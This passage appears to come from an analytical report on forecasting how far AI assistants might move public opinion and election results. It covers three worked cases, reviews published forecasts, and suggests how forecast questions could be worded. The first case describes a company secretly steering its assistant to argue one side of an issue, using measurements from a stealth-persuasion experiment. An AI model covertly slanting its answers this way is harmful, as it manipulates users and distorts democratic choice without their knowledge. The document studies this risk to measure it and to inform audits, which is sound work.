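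7. Write down what evidence would change the estimate, and in which direction.

The three cases below follow this procedure. Most of their inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Case | Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider steers one issue | Adults who use the assistant | 30% | Assumed |
| | Effect on the average user | 1 percentage point | Measured in the stealth experiment |
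| Voters ask for advice | Voters who ask a slanted assistant | 10% | Assumed |
| | Those who change their vote as a result | 3% | Assumed |
| | Share of the effect left after opposing messages | 50% | Assumed |
| Campaign buys conversations | Budget | $10 million | Assumed |
| | Cost per persuaded voter | $48 to $74 | Calculated from recruitment tests and a survey experiment |

### A provider steers one issue

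Suppose that 30% of adults use a company's assistant, and that for eight weeks the company secretly has it argue for one side of an issue like basic income. Velez and colleagues measured an effect of 21 percentage points from an overt conversation and 1 point from stealth persuasion. A forecaster who starts from the first would predict a change in national support of 0.30 × 21 = 6.3 points, and one who starts from the second would predict 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 points.

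The larger number would be right only if every user had a whole conversation about the issue and answered a poll right after. The stealth experiment is much closer to what happens when a company quietly steers its assistant. Its result already averages in the 40% of users who never encountered the topic, and it includes any fading of the effect and outside influence during the eight weeks. The only missing factor is the share of adults who use the assistant.

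The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect, −1.6 to 3.7 points, becomes −0.5 to 1.1 points for the population. This range covers only chance variation in the experiment. Its lower end is negative because the measurement was noisy, so it is not a reason to expect a backlash.

The average answers in the same experiment are less noisy and suggest a slightly larger effect. They moved by 0.05 steps on a five-point scale, or about 5 percentage points in total across the four boundaries between answers. The boundary between support and non-support accounts for 1.25 of those points if the movement was spread evenly, or 2.1 if it was as concentrated there as in the overt conversation. Multiplying by 0.30 gives an effect of 0.4 to 0.6 points for the population.

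Many users would already agree with the side a company promoted, which also lowers the estimate. If half of users do, the gain falls by about half. The experiment's payments and economic prompts probably also made its effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. A reasonable central estimate is 0.3 points, and anything from zero to about 1 point is plausible.

Comparison with earlier media also supports the smaller number. A change of 6.3 points would equal the effect that Martin and Yurukoglu's model attributes to Fox News in 2008, after 12 years of broadcasting. Opinion on an unfamiliar policy is easier to change than a presidential vote, but predicting a change that large in eight weeks would still require a lot of justification.

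The estimate should rise if audits find that the assistant argues at length, or if the company has trained the model to persuade. The company would probably lose users if the assistant argued at length. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from stealth conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. The stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher than the new ones on a separate model that predicts which replies users prefer.

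### Voters ask a slanted assistant for advice

In the second case, 10% of voters ask an assistant that favors one candidate how to vote. Three percent of them switch to that candidate from the opponent, and opposing messages undo half of the effect by election day. The change in the candidate's vote share is

0.10 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points.

In a two-way race, a 0.15-point shift in vote share changes the margin by twice as much, 0.3 points. With 5 million voters, 7,500 people switch and the margin moves by 15,000 votes.

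No study measures this combination directly, so the forecaster has to check each assumption against the nearest evidence. The assumed 10% is high, since only about 3% of adults in Pew's October 2026 survey had asked a chatbot for suggestions about how to choose. The assumed 3% switching rate falls between the American and Canadian results in Lin and colleagues' experiments. If each AI in those experiments accounted for half of the gap in stated votes, one conversation moved 1 to 1.5% of Americans and 4 to 5% of Canadians.

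Bailey and Torres report that the AI arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 scale points. This is not the percentage of voters who switched, so it doesn't support a figure of 3 or 4%.

If 3% of voters ask an AI assistant for voting advice and 1.25% of them switch, the estimate falls to about 0.02 percentage points, an eighth of the original. The estimate would rise if surveys before the next election found many more people asking for such advice, or if the contest were an obscure ballot measure.

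### A campaign buys conversations

The third case assumes a budget of $10 million. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbot conversations cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, so the budget would be enough to persuade between 10,000,000 ÷ 74 ≈ 135,000 and 10,000,000 ÷ 48 ≈ 208,000 voters, if costs did not rise with scale.

They almost certainly would. The $48 figure comes from Prolific, where talking with every active American user would cost only about $263,000 and persuade about 5,500 people. To persuade more, the campaign would have to recruit elsewhere.

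The researchers' paid test on Meta's platforms cost $264 in advertising and gift cards. At the same prices and response rate, showing the advertisement once to every American adult would cost about $8.4 million and persuade about 115,000 people. That number is below the range above, even though the calculation assumes that every adult uses Meta's platforms.

The limit is tighter for a campaign that needs votes in one place. In a state with 5 million adults, the same method would persuade about 2,200 people for $160,000. The number of people willing to talk would limit the campaign long before its budget did.

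These figures also assume that a conversation keeps its full survey effect. If it kept only 14%, the median estimate for video advertising from Chen and colleagues' experts, the 135,000 to 208,000 people would fall to between 19,000 and 29,000. The experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, which would give between about 1,400 and 125,000 people.

Fourteen percent may be too low for a chatbot, because someone who chooses to have a conversation probably pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But the forecast could also be too high, because it leaves out opponents' replies and because winning votes for a candidate would be harder than winning supporters for a policy. A randomized test that recruited voters through ordinary advertisements and surveyed them a month later would improve this forecast more than a better model would.

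### Combining the ranges

When a forecast multiplies several uncertain inputs, it is tempting to multiply all the low values for the bottom of the range and all the high values for the top. The result is too wide if the inputs are independent, because they are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each input could be off by a factor f in either direction. Independent errors then combine as

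overall factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)).

If four independent inputs are each uncertain by a factor of three, adding their uncertainties in quadrature on a log scale gives a combined factor of exp(2 × ln 3) = 3² = 9. A central estimate of 0.2 percentage points would then range from about 0.02 to 1.8. Multiplying the extremes instead would give a factor of 3⁴ = 81.

For the voting-advice case, suppose the share of voters who ask and the share who switch could each be three times higher or lower than estimated, and the part of the effect left after opposing messages could be twice or half its estimate, from 25% to 100%. Together, these make the forecast uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 in either direction, so the change in vote share is between 0.03 and 0.8 percentage points. This method does not work for an input that could be zero or negative, such as the stealth effect. A forecaster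 can instead draw thousands of random values for each input, multiply them, and look at the spread of the results.

The formula also shows which input deserves more research. If reach is uncertain by a factor of 10 and persuasiveness by a factor of 2, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of about 11. Learning the exact persuasiveness would reduce that only to 10, while learning the exact reach would reduce it to 2. If exposure usually varies more than persuasiveness, as *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues, better data on who discusses politics with assistants would often improve a forecast more than another persuasion experiment.

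The inputs may not be independent. If people come to rely on assistants for political judgments, more of them will ask, and they may accept more of what they read and return more often. If they lose trust, all three could fall together. Errors in the same direction compound, which widens the range. If four inputs are each uncertain threefold, the overall uncertainty factor depends on how correlated their errors are on a logarithmic scale.

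| Correlation between each pair of errors | Overall factor |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4 |
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 81 |

The correlation could also be negative, because a message brief enough to fit into many conversations persuades each person less. A forecaster who underestimates reach may therefore overestimate the effect on each person. But forecasters rarely have data on these correlations, and a ninefold range is too narrow if they assume independence only for convenience.

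### Why one number is not enough

A product of uncertain inputs has a long upper tail. If the voting-advice range of 0.03 to 0.8 points is a 90% range and the errors follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median is 0.15 points but the mean is 0.26. The change then has about a 12% chance of exceeding half a point and a 3% chance of exceeding a full point.

Someone who reads only the median might ignore a small risk of a large effect, which an election official needs to know about when deciding whether to pay for audits. A journalist asking what probably happened needs the median, since the top of the range might be mistaken for a prediction if read alone, as happened with the upper estimate of the votes Google could have shifted in 2016.

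A calculated range also leaves out the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong study. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company behind the steered assistant stops being subtle and gets half of its users into a full argument about the issue. Support would then change by 0.30 × 0.5 × 21 ≈ 3.2 points. The median forecast stays near 0.3, but the mean rises to 0.44. Reporting the two scenarios separately is more useful than reporting only the mean, which obscures the second one.

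### When a small average matters

Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. How often it would matter depends on how many elections are that close. Suppose an assistant favors one candidate in a competitive race, and that without the assistant, the candidate's margin is equally likely to be anywhere from a 5-point loss to a 5-point win. A 0.3-point gain in the margin reverses the result only if the candidate would have lost by less than 0.3 points, which has a probability of 0.3 ÷ 10 = 3%. If the assistant favored the same party in 30 such races, it would change about one result on average.

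An effect this small could decide which party controls a closely divided legislature, although no poll would detect the change in opinion. It would not change the result of a race that one side was going to win by 10 points.

Small effects also matter more if they all favor the same side. Suppose an assistant moves opinion by 0.3 points on each of 25 issues. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the average movement toward one party is typically about 0.06 points per issue (0.3 ÷ √25). If every change favors the same party, the average is 0.3 points, five times as large. A voter who hardly notices a difference on any single issue could then find one party somewhat more agreeable overall.

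A company that wanted this result would have to change its assistant's answers on many subjects, and Velez and colleagues point out that auditors would have more chances to notice. An unintended slant shared by several assistants would be just as easy to find, but no single company would have an obvious reason to correct it.

### Published forecasts and how they stand

The best-known forecast about AI persuasion comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In a post on October 25, 2023, he said he expected AI to become "capable of superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence (University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). He added that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*).

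The first part has come true for typed conversations with strangers. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters, canvassers and tournament winners, the AI had an estimated effect of 13.9 scale points, compared with 9.9 for the best individual human. The AI was ahead on all ten issues tested. The researchers note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that people who already know each other, such as friends or a doctor and patient, can be unusually persuasive.

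Whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" superhuman general intelligence is harder to judge, because Altman gave no test for either. He also predicted an ability rather than a change in public opinion. The AI's effect in those experiments had fallen to 1.9 points after a median of ten months, so one conversation with even a superhuman persuader may have little lasting effect.

By October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary in Cowen (2025), *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Accidental persuasion is also the hardest route to forecast, because the main experiments use models instructed to persuade.

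Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, made a more detailed forecast in his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* quotes the passage in which campaigns train models on polling data to produce whatever content moves people toward a chosen opinion. In the essay's scenario, AI propaganda and censorship then divide Americans into separate online worlds by 2026.

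Many of the essay's other predictions did well, but in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo was asked about the propaganda and said "I basically missed this". Five years after making the forecast, he said that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realizing it, or it might be negligible.

Forecasts about the 2026 midterms have a similar problem. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025) predicted that one party, probably the Republicans, would use AI much more than the other. This could give that party a systematic advantage if AI delivered even part of the promised improvement in persuasion and campaign strategy. The elections took place in November, but nobody seems to have measured such an advantage.

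Measuring the effect may take a while. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) warned that the most important political uses of AI might not become known until 2027 or later. Similarly, Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning while relying heavily on digital advertising, and outsiders understood this only afterwards.

By contrast, Felix Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future and that a slow loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger. The central estimates in the cases above are compatible with his first claim for most elections, but they do not rule out an effect on the result of a very close one.

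Forecasting platforms hosted a narrower question about whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that one of its systems posed a "High" persuasion risk before safety measures. The company had rated its o1-preview model "Medium". On Metaculus, the community forecast was 40% when eight people had answered and 52% when eleven had, according to *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). A parallel Metaculus question from a Harvard student group closed in February 2025 at 41%, with ten forecasters. With so few people, one or two new answers can noticeably change the result.

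In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it rates under this framework and said it would handle persuasion risks in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) had included the same question in a survey of 421 respondents, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, and announced that they would resolve the question as ambiguous. We therefore can't tell from the forecasts whether the forecasters were right about persuasion.

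We would not have learned much from a "High" rating either. Chen and colleagues criticized OpenAI's rating of its o1 model for relying mainly on how persuasive people thought a message was. Earlier research had found that such judgments rarely match how much messages change opinions.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

"How much will AI change public opinion by 2028?" is a poor forecast question because no poll could answer it. To reliably detect a change of 0.3 percentage points between two polls, each poll would need about 436,000 respondents, even if everyone sampled answered honestly. Ordinary polls have about a thousand, and errors from people who refuse to take part can easily exceed 0.3 points.

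Even a perfect poll would not show what caused a change in opinion. The economy, scandals and news coverage also affect opinion, and there is no comparable country without AI assistants. People who avoid assistants are a poor comparison group, because they differ from users in age and interests and may hear AI-written arguments from friends or in search results.

Forecasting questions work better when they ask about something a study can measure. A useful model is a question about work from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027* explains that the answer will come from a future edition of a named St. Louis Fed study, or from a similar study that an appointed panel selects. This provides a fallback if the original study stops, which the questions about OpenAI's rating lacked. There seems to be no published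 expert-panel forecast of how far AI will move political opinion.

A question about a steered assistant could read: "By December 31, 2028, will a preregistered experiment in which at least 2,500 adults use an AI assistant for eight weeks or more find that a hidden instruction moved average opinion on a political issue by more than 0.10 SD?" The question should specify that the effect is measured across everyone assigned to the steered assistant, so that researchers cannot count only the people whom the message reached. If several experiments qualify, the answer should come from the largest, because otherwise one lucky result out of ten would be enough for a "yes". If none qualifies, a panel named in advance should choose the closest study or cancel the question.

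Effects on average opinion are easier to estimate than effects on the percentage of people who support a position. An experiment the size of Velez and colleagues' can distinguish a 0.03 SD effect on average opinion from a 0.10 SD effect, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 1-percentage-point change in support from a 3-point change. Reliably detecting a 1-point change would require about 37,000 participants.

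Forecasters could give probabilities for several thresholds, such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 SD, which would show both their median and how likely they think a large effect is. They could also forecast what share of American adults Pew will find using chatbots for election information in October 2028, compared with 8% in October 2026. If a forecast is wrong, having both answers would help show whether the forecaster misjudged how persuasive assistants are or how many people use them for politics.
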